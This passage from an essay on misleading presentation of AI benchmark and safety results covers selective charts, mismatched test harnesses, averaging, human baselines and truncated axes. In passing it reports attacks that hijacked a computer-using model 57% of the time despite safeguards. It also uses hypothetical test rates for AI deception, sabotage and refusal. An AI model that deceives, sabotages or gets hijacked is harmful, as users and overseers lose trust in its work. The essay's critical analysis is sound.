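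The 78.8% score measures what the model could do if its safeguards failed, if someone stole the model, or if a customer had permission to use it without safeguards. The 1.0% score measures what people can expect to get from the finished product in normal use. It doesn't measure what a determined attacker could get, unless the testers also tried hard to get round the safeguards. A chart titled "Low cyber risk" would therefore need the results of such an attempt as well as both scores.

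Safeguards don't always close Opus 4.8's robustness gap, although the card's summary says they do in practice. In one test, attackers had 200 attempts to hijack the model while it was operating a computer with safeguards on. They reportedly succeeded 57% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 14.3% of the time against Opus 4.7.

### The flights without damage

The best-known case of selection in a safety decision is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning because of the cold forecast. They were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the booster joints. Managers at both organisations decided to go ahead. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board.

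The evidence the two sides discussed that evening came from earlier flights with O-ring damage. One was at 53°F (12°C) and another at 75°F (24°C), so temperature did not seem to explain the damage. The engineers' charts left out the flights without damage. This is an easy mistake to make, because a flight on which nothing went wrong seems irrelevant to what causes damage.

NASA had boosters to examine from 23 earlier flights, and on seven of those flights the O-rings in the joints between booster segments were damaged.

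| Temperature at the joint | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F (18°C) | 4 | 0 |
| 65°F or above | 3 | 16 |

Four of the seven damaged flights were on cold days and three were on warm ones, so those flights alone show little sign of a pattern. Adding the other 16 flights shows that all four cold-day flights were damaged, but only three of the 19 warm-day flights were. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones.

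The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley reanalysed all 23 flights in 1989. They estimated that launching at 31°F (about −1°C), the temperature they used for Challenger, carried at least a 13% chance of catastrophic O-ring failure, and that waiting for 60°F would have reduced this to about 2%. The 13% is rather uncertain because no earlier flight had been colder than 53°F, so they had to extend the trend far beyond the data.

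Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on data graphics, argued that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but displayed their evidence badly. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues rejected this account in 2002. They argued that Tufte's own chart relied on temperatures the engineers did not have, mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and measured the wrong kind of damage, since the engineers were most worried about hot gas blowing past the seals. Roger Boisjoly was one of the engineers who had opposed the launch, so he had a personal interest in the dispute, but he also knew what evidence they had. If he and his colleagues are right, Tufte was unfair to blame the engineers, and a better chart might not have been possible that night. Either way, leaving out the undamaged flights hid the pattern.

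An AI developer would make the same mistake if it analysed only its model's failures. Suppose that model B was tested on 400 prompt-injection items, 350 of them web pages and 50 emails, and that 20 of its 28 failures involved web pages and eight involved emails. The model failed on 16% of the emails and about 6% of the web pages, but the failure counts alone would make web pages look like the bigger problem.

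### When selection is justified

Publishers can fairly reply that every report has to select, and that some tests deserve to be left out.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AI agent's examination of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, such as wrong reference answers or instructions that omit something the grader requires. The share was 42.2% for tests of safety and alignment. Removing faulty tasks changed the rankings of models, so a publisher can make its report more accurate by dropping a broken test.

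The auditing agent also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared its findings on Terminal-Bench 2, a coding benchmark, with repairs that the benchmark's maintainers had proposed independently. Only 58% of the findings strictly matched a repair, but the true accuracy is probably higher because the maintainers had not looked for every fault. Because faults are so common and open to dispute, a company that dislikes a result can often find a respectable reason to drop the test. That reason is more credible if the company also drops faulty tests on which its model did well.

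Lack of space is a weaker excuse. Dau and colleagues point out that a scatter plot can summarise any number of data sets in very little room, and that researchers can put the details online. The imaginary company could have fitted six pairs of bars into its chart almost as easily as three. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's anonymous blog post *The table was honest*, xAI's launch page for Grok 4.6 in August 2026 includes a table of ten tests and four models, below a video and some other material. Competitors have seven of the ten best scores. xAI used the best of the competitors' self-reported or publicly available scores, which if anything favours them.

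Leaving out plots is acceptable if the conclusion would still hold with them included. The results on jailbreaks, deception and sabotage undermine the claim "Model B is safer", but "Model B resists prompt injection better than model A" would still hold because none of the other five tests is relevant to it. A company can therefore often fix a selective chart by narrowing its title instead of adding the missing results.

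It also matters whether the company chose the plots before it knew the results. In the example of 12 tests, a company whose model is no safer has a 6% chance of showing four wins if it chose the plots beforehand, and a 93% chance if it chose them afterward. Outsiders can seldom find out when a company made its choice. Dau and colleagues faced the same problem with their archive. From about 2006 to 2011, users had to promise informally to test on every data set. Some tested on only a few anyway, and may, Dau and colleagues suspect, have avoided citing the archive so that nobody would notice. Dau and colleagues are happier with researchers who explain a limited choice, such as a team that used 17 data sets with relatively few cases because its method was slow.

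Choosing which tests to show before seeing the results is not enough to make a report fair. A company whose models have always done well at refusing harmful requests can commit to that test a year ahead with little risk of a bad result, and a set of tests chosen in good faith may still leave out the ones on which the new model got worse. Choosing after seeing the results does not always make the conclusion false. If model B had won all six tests, a company that then picked the three most impressive results would have exaggerated the improvement, but B would still have been safer on everything the company tested.

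Readers can check whether a conclusion still holds with the omitted plots included only if the publisher has released those results somewhere. For example, anyone willing to spend an afternoon reading the Opus 4.8 system card can check the safety claims in the launch post. If a company publishes only a launch post, readers have to trust its choice of charts.

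## Putting several results into one chart

A company can publish every result it has and still mislead readers by merging results that were separate, or measured differently, into one figure or number. Readers compare side-by-side bars and expect an average to describe the things it averages, but the data don't always support those readings.

### Bars from different test settings

When a chart shows two models' scores side by side, readers tend to attribute the difference to the models. If the test settings also differ, the gap combines the effects of model and setting, and readers can't tell from the chart how much each contributed.

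A well-known early case is Google's launch of its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) announced that Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. The launch chart showed this score next to 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4.

The two companies had prompted their models differently. GPT-4's score came from "5-shot" prompting, in which the prompt contains five example questions with answers. Ultra's came from CoT@32, in which the model writes out 32 chains of reasoning. If enough of them agree on an answer, that answer counts. Otherwise, the model gives a single answer without written reasoning. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), gives both models' scores with both methods.

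| Comparison | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Both CoT@32 | 90.04% | 87.29% | Ultra by 2.75 points |
| Launch chart | 90.0% | 86.4% | Ultra by 3.6 points |

The gap in the launch chart is larger than in either fair comparison. CoT@32 raised Ultra's score by more than six points and GPT-4's by less than one, so most of Ultra's apparent lead came from prompting. Prompting also put Ultra above the benchmark paper's estimate of 89.8% for human experts; with 5-shot prompting, it scored six points below that estimate.

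The mismatch may have come from a rule that looks sensible. According to the chart's caption, Google used GPT-4's reported scores and ran its own tests only where a reported score was missing. OpenAI had reported an MMLU score, so Google used it, even though Google's own report contained a better match. The report does print the prompting method under each score, and its MMLU row alone mixes at least four methods across nine models. The Decoder, an AI news site, called Google's message "somewhat misleading". It also reported that about a week later Microsoft got GPT-4 to 90.10% with more elaborate prompting, which took the record without a new model.

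### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A similar comparison appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing context, which for Astra preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

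ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* sets out the results in separate columns, with a row for each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter harness and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

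The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a single row for ARC-AGI-3, with 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". The other two scores came from the Standard harness. A reader who skips the footnote will conclude that Astra scored about 13 times as much as Sol and more than three times as much as Opus 5. With all three models on the Standard harness, Astra scored eight times as much as Sol and about twice as much as Opus 5.

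Many people skipped the footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. Since technology journalists left it out, it seems fair to call the row misleading by the competent-reader standard, although every number in it is correct. The improvement is real, because 62.7% is still far above 7.8%, but the row exaggerates it.

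OpenAI has a good argument for its harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published five weeks before the launch, explains that the official harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's products do neither, so a customer would see a more capable model than the official score implied. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

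ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings open to all of a provider's customers. He acknowledges "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considers it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare through the same interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize reports the results separately and labels each with its harness.

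The argument for OpenAI's settings doesn't justify the row in its table, because Sol's 7.8% came from the harness that OpenAI says holds its models back. If OpenAI wanted to show customers what they would get, it should have used its settings for Sol too. Opus 5 might also do much better with a different harness. TNW reports that it went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. This makes the gap in OpenAI's table hard to interpret, though it doesn't prove that Opus 5 is as good as Astra, since Nvidia may have designed its harness with these games in mind.

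Comparisons can also mix scores from different sets of questions. The Decoder's headline about Sol beating Opus 5 is based on Sol's 38.3% on the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses for its official results. The two scores also came from different harnesses. On the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private set, which shows that the choice of games can matter a lot.

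Other rows of OpenAI's table also need footnotes. On a test of attacks on recently discovered browser vulnerabilities, Astra scores 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. OpenAI notes that a 300-turn limit held Sol's score down, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Both of Sol's scores are defensible, but the table has room for only one, and the choice determines whether Astra's score is about seven times Sol's or a little over three times. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI changed Sol's score to 11.5% after publication, then considered changing it back because customers could not buy that level of reasoning effort.

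The table also gives each model's best score across all effort levels. Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 came at high effort, and it scored slightly lower at maximum effort. Picking the best of six scores makes little difference here, because they range from 96.7% to 99.9%, but it would make a big difference on the Standard harness, where they range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

### Averages over tests

When several tests are averaged, which model has the better average can depend on how much each test counts. Readers may still conclude that the model with the better average is better overall.

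The imaginary company could combine its six safety tests into one chart in two obvious ways. It could divide the total failures by the total number of items (2,190), which gives 8.6% for old model A (188 failures) and 7.4% for new model B (161 failures). Or it could average the six failure rates with equal weight, which gives 11.2% for A and 13.0% for B. B looks safer in the first chart and less safe in the second.

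Both figures are weighted averages of the same six rates. Pooling gives each test a weight in proportion to its number of items.

| Test | Change from A to B, in points | Weight when pooled | Weight when averaged equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | −2 | 45.7% | 16.7% |
| Jailbreaks | +6 | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Prompt injection | −5 | 18.3% | 16.7% |
| Fabricated claims | −1 | 22.8% | 16.7% |
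| Deception in coding | +8 | 2.3% | 16.7% |
| Sabotage in agent tasks | +5 | 1.8% | 16.7% |

Harmful requests count 25 times as much as sabotage in the pooled figure, though the company may not have decided that they matter that much more. Harmful requests are quick to write and grade, while a sabotage test needs a realistic task for the model to damage, so the company has 1,000 harmful requests and 40 sabotage tests. If it had written 650 jailbreak items instead of 200, and the failure rates had stayed the same, the pooled figures would have tied at 10.5%. With more than 650, A would have come out ahead.

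Pooling makes sense when the test items are a representative sample of what the model will face, which is seldom true of safety tests. If harmful requests made up 46% of the difficult situations B met in use, the pooled rate would estimate how often B fails in such situations.

Equal weights make the result depend heavily on the smallest tests, even though they look neutral. B had four more failures than A on deception and two more on sabotage. Without those six failures, B's equal-weight average would be 10.8%, and B would look safer than A in both charts. The result also depends on how the company divides its tests. If it reported the jailbreak test as three tests, one for each type of attack, jailbreaks would count three times.

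This reversal resembles Simpson's paradox but has a different cause. In Simpson's paradox, one model does better on every test but looks worse when the results are pooled, which can happen only if the models faced different mixes of items. Suppose model C fails on 4% of harmful requests and 20% of jailbreaks, and model D fails on 3% and 15%. If C is tested on 900 harmful requests and 100 jailbreaks, and D on 100 harmful requests and 900 jailbreaks, C's pooled failure rate is 5.6% and D's is 13.8%. D looks much worse, despite doing better on both tests, because most of its items were jailbreaks, which both models fail more often.

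Models A and B each attempted the same 2,190 items, so this can't happen to them. If B had beaten A on all six tests, it would have had the higher average under any set of weights. The two averages rank the models differently only because B won some tests and lost others, and which tests matter more can't be calculated from the scores.

When a model refuses to answer some questions, its score can cover a different mix of questions from the other models' scores. OpenAI left two of Anthropic's models out of three science tests because, according to OpenAI, they refused most of the questions. This was better than scoring them only on the questions they answered, which would have given them a different and perhaps easier set of questions than the other models faced.

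### Composite indexes

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one score, usually to rank models. As with an average, the score depends on how the benchmarks are weighted, and it can hide large changes in individual benchmark scores that cancel out.

Artificial Analysis publishes a widely quoted composite score, the Intelligence Index. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scores 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the index and the earlier Sol scores 60.9. TNW describes large differences between the two models. Astra's hallucination rate on one knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%. It improved substantially on long office tasks but lost about as much on a test weighted by the economic value of the work. It also got worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. A reader who saw only the index scores could conclude that the models are almost the same, which would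 be a mistake for someone choosing one for banking support.

Publishers also update their indexes, with good reason, because old tests become too easy and their questions leak into training data. The day after that assessment of Astra, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of its index, with harder tasks and more private questions. Scores on the new version are on a different scale, so a chart that joins them to old scores can make a change of test look like a trend.

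The imaginary company could make this mistake with a safety index equal to 100 minus the average of the six failure rates. A scores 88.8 and B scores 87.0. The company then drops the harmful-request test because both models do well on it, and calls the result version 2, where A scores 87.4 and B scores 84.8. If a chart shows A's published version 1 score next to B's version 2 score, safety seems to fall by 4.0 points. When both models are scored on the same version, the fall is 1.8 points on version 1 and 2.6 on version 2.

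One remedy is to test some models on both versions and work out how to convert the scores. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried this with seven models that had scores on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. By Costa's best estimate, a model with twice another's horizon on the old version had about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. Multiplying every old score by the same number would not have worked, because it would have kept that ratio at two.

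He also compared six models' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Whether a simple shift fitted the scores depended on the mathematical scale he used. He estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift would take between 23 and 31 models with both scores, so samples this small can't settle much. His paper is a single-author preprint, but its practical advice is sound. Until someone has tested enough models on both versions, a chart should start a new line when the version changes.

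### Scores rescaled to a human baseline

Some benchmarks express a model's score relative to human performance. A bar that reaches 100% then suggests that the model is as good as a human, but the meaning of that comparison depends on which people the benchmark used as its baseline.

ARC-AGI-3 uses such a scale. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level of a game is

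(human actions ÷ model actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that takes fewer gets no bonus. Later levels count for more. The formula therefore merges two things, whether a model finishes a level and how efficiently it does so. A total of 25% could mean that the model finished every level with twice the baseline's actions. Ignoring the extra weight for later levels, it could also mean that the model matched the baseline on a quarter of the levels and failed the rest. Those are very different players.

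People don't necessarily score 100% on this scale either. Humans can solve all the games, but when ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, it set the baseline for each game at the second-best of ten first-time players, and a typical person would score well below that. Using ARC Prize's records, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Sol's 38.3% on those games looks poor beside a "human" line at 100% but respectable beside one at 48%. OpenAI benefits from the lower line, but its estimate is plausible because the baseline was so demanding.

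In its September post about Astra, ARC Prize describes the baseline as the median number of actions among players who completed a level, which is easier to match. ARC Prize may have changed the scoring, or it may use the median only to compare numbers of actions. Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra's capped score could not show this, because a model that only matched the baseline on every level would also get 100%.

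The human figure for MMLU is no more certain. Google's claim that Ultra outperformed experts is based on a quarter-point lead over a single estimate. Costa recommends that anyone publishing a human baseline define who the people were and how expert they were, give them the same tools and time as the model, and report the uncertainty. A chart can then use a label like "average first-time player" instead of "human".

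### Two vertical axes

A chart with two vertical axes shows two quantities in different units, one on the left-hand scale and the other on the right. The designer chooses how the two scales line up, so the lines' relative heights and slopes and the points where they cross are meaningless, even though the layout encourages readers to compare them.

Suppose the imaginary company adds a coding test, on which A scores 50% and B scores 60%. It plots these scores on a left axis that runs from 0 to 100%, and the jailbreak failure rates, 20% and 26%, on a right axis.

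The same data can give different impressions depending on where the right axis ends, even if it always starts at zero. If the axis runs to 30%, the failure line lies above the coding line and climbs twice as steeply, so the company seems to be accepting a lot of risk for a little more skill. If it runs to 50%, the failure line lies below the coding line and the two rise at nearly the same rate. If it runs to 42%, the lines cross between A and B, which makes it look as though risk has just overtaken ability.

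Isenberg, Bezerianos and colleagues studied a related design in *A Study on Dual-Scale Data Charts* (2011). They asked people to compare lengths and distances on charts that showed one set of data at two magnifications, such as a whole series together with an enlarged part of it. They concluded that designers should avoid charts that lay one scale over the other. This is some indirect evidence against two vertical axes, because their charts did not combine quantities in different units.

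Two separate charts, one above the other, would show both trends without suggesting that their heights are comparable. If the aim is to show how the two quantities are related, a scatter plot is better. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost and joins the points for one model at different levels of reasoning effort. Readers can see how a model's score changes as more money is spent, and whether any lines cross doesn't depend on the designer's choice of scale.

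### Radar charts

A radar chart plots a model's score on each test along a separate spoke and joins the points into a polygon. The polygon's area depends partly on the arbitrary order of the spokes, but readers tend to treat the area as a measure of overall performance.

Two neighbouring spokes and the line between their marks form a triangle. If the chart has k spokes, the angle between neighbours is 2π/k, and the triangle's area is half the product of the two scores times the sine of that angle. Adding up all k triangles gives

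area = ½ sin(2π/k) × (s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + … + sₖs₁)

where s₁ to sₖ are the scores in the order of the spokes. Each score is multiplied by its neighbours, so a high score adds more area next to another high score than next to a low one.

The area of a model's radar chart depends on the order of its scores. Suppose the model has three scores of 0.9 and three of 0.3. If the chart groups the high scores together, the products of neighboring scores add up to 2.34 and the area is about 1.01. If it alternates high and low scores, the products add up to 1.62 and the area is about 0.70. The grouped polygon is 44% larger, although the scores are identical.

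Reordering the spokes can even change which model looks better. Suppose the imaginary company draws its six failure rates as a radar chart, so the model with the smaller polygon looks safer. If the spokes run in the order sabotage, deception, jailbreaks, fabricated claims, harmful requests and prompt injection, B's three worst results are side by side and its polygon is 60% larger than A's. If the order is jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception, harmful requests, sabotage and fabricated claims, those three results are separated and B's polygon is 3% smaller than A's.

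Area also exaggerates differences, because doubling every score makes the polygon four times as large. Higher scores must be better on every spoke or worse on every spoke. In OpenAI's alignment results for Astra, five of the six rows are marked "lower is better", while the sixth, on which Astra scores 100%, is not. A radar chart of that table would have a polygon of meaningless size unless some of the scores were reversed.

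A row of paired bars is at least as good as a radar chart for comparing two models on a single measure, or for seeing at a glance that one model's results are uneven. Unlike reordering a radar chart's spokes, reordering the bars doesn't change how large either model looks.

### When merging is worth it

If results aren't merged, a report often ends up with more charts than anyone can use. No reader can keep 60 plots in mind, but someone choosing between two models has to weigh the results somehow. If the publisher doesn't weigh them openly, the reader will do it from memory, probably giving the most weight to the most striking chart.

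If the company states its weights, readers can at least dispute them. If it also publishes the six separate rates, a hospital that thinks deception matters more than fabricated claims can recalculate the average with its own weights. It can also check whether the same model ranks as safer under other reasonable weights. For A and B, the ranking changes, so the company shouldn't title a chart of either average "Model B is safer". If B had done better on all six tests, an average would have shown the direction of the change correctly, though its size would still depend on the weights.

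An outsider's index can also correct for a developer's choice of benchmarks. Astra beats Sol on every capability benchmark for which OpenAI's launch table gives both scores, usually by a clear margin and in several cases by a huge one. The table also includes Artificial Analysis's index, which covers tests on which Astra got worse, and there the two are 0.3 points apart. The index doesn't show where Astra improved, but it was the only row with any sign of a decline.

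Averages are least suitable when a low rate of one kind of failure can't make up for a high rate of another. B's lower rate of prompt injection doesn't help a customer whose files B has sabotaged. A publisher should show the result for such a serious failure separately, however many other tests the publisher combines.

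## How the choice of scale changes the impression

A chart can show results from the same test, run in the same setting, for every model the publisher tried, and still mislead readers about how much the models differ. The designer has to choose where the axis starts and ends, whether equal distances on it represent equal differences or equal ratios, and in which direction the values increase. These choices change how the same results look.

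### Truncated axes and the lie factor

A truncated axis, which starts somewhere other than zero, matters most in bar charts, because readers compare the lengths of the bars. When the axis starts at zero, a bar twice as long stands for a number twice as large. Truncating the axis removes the same length from every bar, which is a larger share of a short bar than of a long one.

Edward Tufte's lie factor measures the resulting exaggeration:

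lie factor = size of the effect in the graphic ÷ size of the effect in the data

The size of an effect is the change from a first value to a second, divided by the first. A lie factor of 1 means the drawing is in proportion to the data. Suppose the imaginary company plots its jailbreak results, 20% for old model A and 26% for new model B, on an axis that starts at 18%. B's failure rate is 30% higher than A's, but the bars are 2 and 8 units tall, so B's bar is 300% taller. The lie factor is 300 divided by 30, or 10.

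There is a shortcut for bars. If the axis starts at b, the first value is x and the second is y, the drawn effect is (y − x)/(x − b) and the effect in the data is (y − x)/x. Dividing one by the other gives

lie factor = x/(x − b)

The second value cancels out, so the exaggeration depends only on how close the start of the axis is to the first value. If the axis started at 10% instead of 18%, the lie factor of the company's chart would drop from 10 to 2. A designer who wants to make a small gap visible will tend to start the axis just below the lowest score, where the lie factor is largest.

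A well-known AI example is a bar chart near the top of Anthropic's November 2025 launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. It shows six models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems from open-source Python projects. According to an image description in Kellogg's thread *Opus 4.5*, the vertical axis runs from 70 to 82, and each bar has its score above it. Trilogy AI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5* also identifies the axis as truncated, calls the figure a "chart crime", and redraws it with a continuous axis.

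Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2%. On an axis that starts at 70%, their bars are 10.9 and 6.2 units tall, so the Opus bar is 76% taller for a score that is 6.2% higher. The lie factor, which is the ratio of those two percentages, is about 12. It rises to about 17 when Opus 4.5 is compared with the lowest score in the chart, 74.5% for the older Claude Opus 4.1.

The lie factor also depends on which bar counts as the first. If it is Opus 4.5's, Gemini's bar is 43% shorter for a score that is 6% lower, which gives a lie factor of about 7. The lie factor is therefore useful for showing that a drawing is out of proportion, but not for ranking charts precisely. Some charts have a much higher lie factor than Anthropic's, whichever bar counts as the first. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News chart of tax rates in which one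 bar is six times as tall as the other, although the higher rate is only 1.13 times the lower. Its lie factor is close to 40.

Anthropic's bars have the right order and the right labels, unlike those on OpenAI's GPT-5 slides. Readers can correctly conclude that Opus 4.5 had the highest score, and the chart can mislead them only about the size of the lead.

### What experiments with readers found

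Several groups of researchers have tested how people read such charts. Their results mostly suggest that bar length still influences readers when the scores are printed on the bars, although a publisher might argue that the printed scores make judging by length unnecessary.

*How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (Pandey et al., 2015) is an early study of common chart distortions. It separates exaggeration, where readers get the direction right but the size wrong, from reversal, where they get the direction wrong. According to a summary by Ezera (2016), 330 people answered "how much" questions about exaggeration and "what" questions about reversal, and the distortions caused major misreadings. A student commentary lists the four techniques tested as a truncated axis, quantities drawn as areas, a line chart with a distorted ratio of width to height, and an upside-down axis. The distorted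 line chart had the biggest effect. The commentary suggests that readers find it harder to imagine the corrected version of a stretched chart than of a truncated one.

Warning people about truncated axes helps only a little. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Vargas Restrepo et al., 2021) reports five studies in which people judged the differences shown in bar charts. Across the studies, 83.5% of participants saw the differences as larger when the axis was truncated. A full explanation of the effect just before the ratings reduced it but did not remove it. People's graph literacy did not predict how strongly truncation affected them, and PhD students were susceptible, including those in quantitative fields.

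Correll and colleagues tested whether it helps to mark the break in the axis. In their first experiment, 40 people each rated 48 simple charts on a five-point scale for how different the values seemed or how fast they were changing. The axes started at 0, 25% or 50%. Moving the start from 0 to 25% raised the average rating by 0.36 points. The researchers found no significant difference between bar and line charts.

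In the second experiment, 32 people rated ordinary truncated bars, bars with a visible break near the bottom, and bars that faded out at the bottom. The markings made no clear difference. The result was at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), so the markings may help slightly, but not enough to rely on.

In the third experiment, which is the most relevant to the Opus 4.5 chart, Correll and colleagues had 25 people type in the values of the first and last bars before rating how severe the change was. The participants estimated the change about equally accurately at every level of truncation, but rated it as more severe when the axis started higher. So someone can know that two models scored 80.9% and 76.2% and still get the impression of a big gap.

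These experiments are limited because the groups were small, the charts had no real subject, and the question "how different are these values?" has no correct answer. Correll and colleagues reject the idea that charts divide neatly into honest and dishonest ones, because nobody can say in general how large a difference ought to look.

Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, asked questions that have correct answers. They showed 122 people bar charts of a company's monthly profits in two years. Some participants had to say which of two months had the bigger difference between the years, and they did equally well whether or not the axis was truncated. Truncating the axis makes all the gaps between bars look larger but keeps them in the same order.

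Percentage changes are more vulnerable. Suppose the imaginary company plots its rates of fabricated claims (10% for A, 9% for B) and jailbreaks (20% and 26%) on one axis that starts at 8%. A's bar is then twice as tall as B's for fabricated claims, while B's is one and a half times as tall as A's for jailbreaks. B's improvement looks proportionally bigger than its decline, although the first rate fell by 10% and the second rose by 30%. With these numbers, the improvement looks proportionally bigger whenever the axis starts above 6.8%.

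When truncation flipped the order in this way, people in Long and Kay's study were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to pick the month with the bigger percentage change. Truncation that kept the order hardly affected them. Long and Kay therefore recommend choosing whether to truncate based on the reader's task. They add that a fixed truncated axis is probably inappropriate if the designer doesn't know what readers will use the chart for. Designers of charts for launch posts usually don't know this.

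Showing both the truncated and the full axis is only a partial solution. In *A Lie Reveals the Truth*, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) found that seeing the full axis reduced the exaggeration only when people saw the two views in a particular order.

### The case for truncating

Darrell Huff, whose *How to Lie With Statistics* made truncated axes notorious, wanted every chart of positive values to include zero. Few specialists now apply that rule to every chart. Correll and colleagues describe a *National Review* chart of global temperature whose axis starts at 0°F, which makes a century of warming look almost like a flat line. 0°F has no special meaning for the climate, so including it only hides the change. Tufte advises that a chart of values over time should have a baseline that shows the data, even if that leaves out zero. Alberto Cairo recommends including zero when a chart shows values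 by length or height, as bars do, but not necessarily when it uses position, as dots and lines do.

A similar argument applies to high test scores, where the remaining errors may matter more than the successes. Opus 4.5 failed on 19.1% of the SWE-bench tasks and Gemini 3 Pro on 23.8%, so Opus 4.5 had about a fifth fewer failures. On an axis from 0 to 100, their score bars look almost the same height, which would mislead someone who has to repair every failure by hand.

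This is a good argument for showing failures, but it doesn't justify the bars that Anthropic drew.

| What the bars show | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Taller bar ÷ shorter bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, axis from 70 | 10.9 units | 6.2 units | 1.76 |
| Score, axis from 0 | 80.9 units | 76.2 units | 1.06 |
| Failures, axis from 0 | 19.1 units | 23.8 units | 1.25 |

Gemini failed 1.25 times as often as Opus 4.5, but the Opus bar in the launch chart is 1.76 times as tall as Gemini's, so the chart exaggerates Opus's lead even for a reader who cares only about failures. A bar chart of failure rates with an axis starting at zero would show that lead without exaggerating it.

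Another argument for truncating is that an axis fitted to the data can help people judge the size of an effect. Correll and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers made the fewest errors when the axis covered 1.5 standard deviations of the data. It is not obvious how to apply this rule to a test that scores each task as a pass or a fail. But with a pass rate of about 80%, the standard deviation across tasks is about 40 points, so the rule would give an axis of about 60 points, compared with the 12 points that Anthropic's axis covers.

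### The reader's reference point

Starting a score axis at zero encourages readers to compare each model with one that solves nothing, though few readers have such a model in mind. The comparison they need depends on the decision they face.

A company with 1,000 similar tasks could expect Opus 4.5 to solve about 47 more than Gemini 3 Pro, leaving aside sampling error and differences between the test and real work. A company that needs a model to succeed at least 95% of the time should reject both, and a line at 95% would be the most useful addition to the chart. A company that pays an engineer to fix each failure should compare the failure rates.

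People who use the previous model need to know whether upgrading is worth the trouble. Trilogy AI quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who went back to Claude Sonnet 4.5 when his early access to Opus 4.5 ended and "kept on working at the same pace". In the launch chart, the Opus 4.5 bar is about 50% taller than Sonnet's, for a score that is 5% higher. Willison's account is one person's impression over a short period, but it fits the small difference in scores better than the large difference in bar height.

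Comparing failures can also mislead when scores are very close to 100%. As of September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 first at 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol third at 96.2%. The leader again has about a fifth fewer failures, but this time the gap is only four tasks out of 500. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now rates the benchmark "Flawed". If some of the remaining tasks are faulty, the last few failures may reflect those faults more than the models' abilities, and a chart that magnifies the failures would also magnify the effect of the faults.

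### Logarithmic axes

Equal distances stand for equal differences on a linear axis but equal ratios on a logarithmic one, where the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100.

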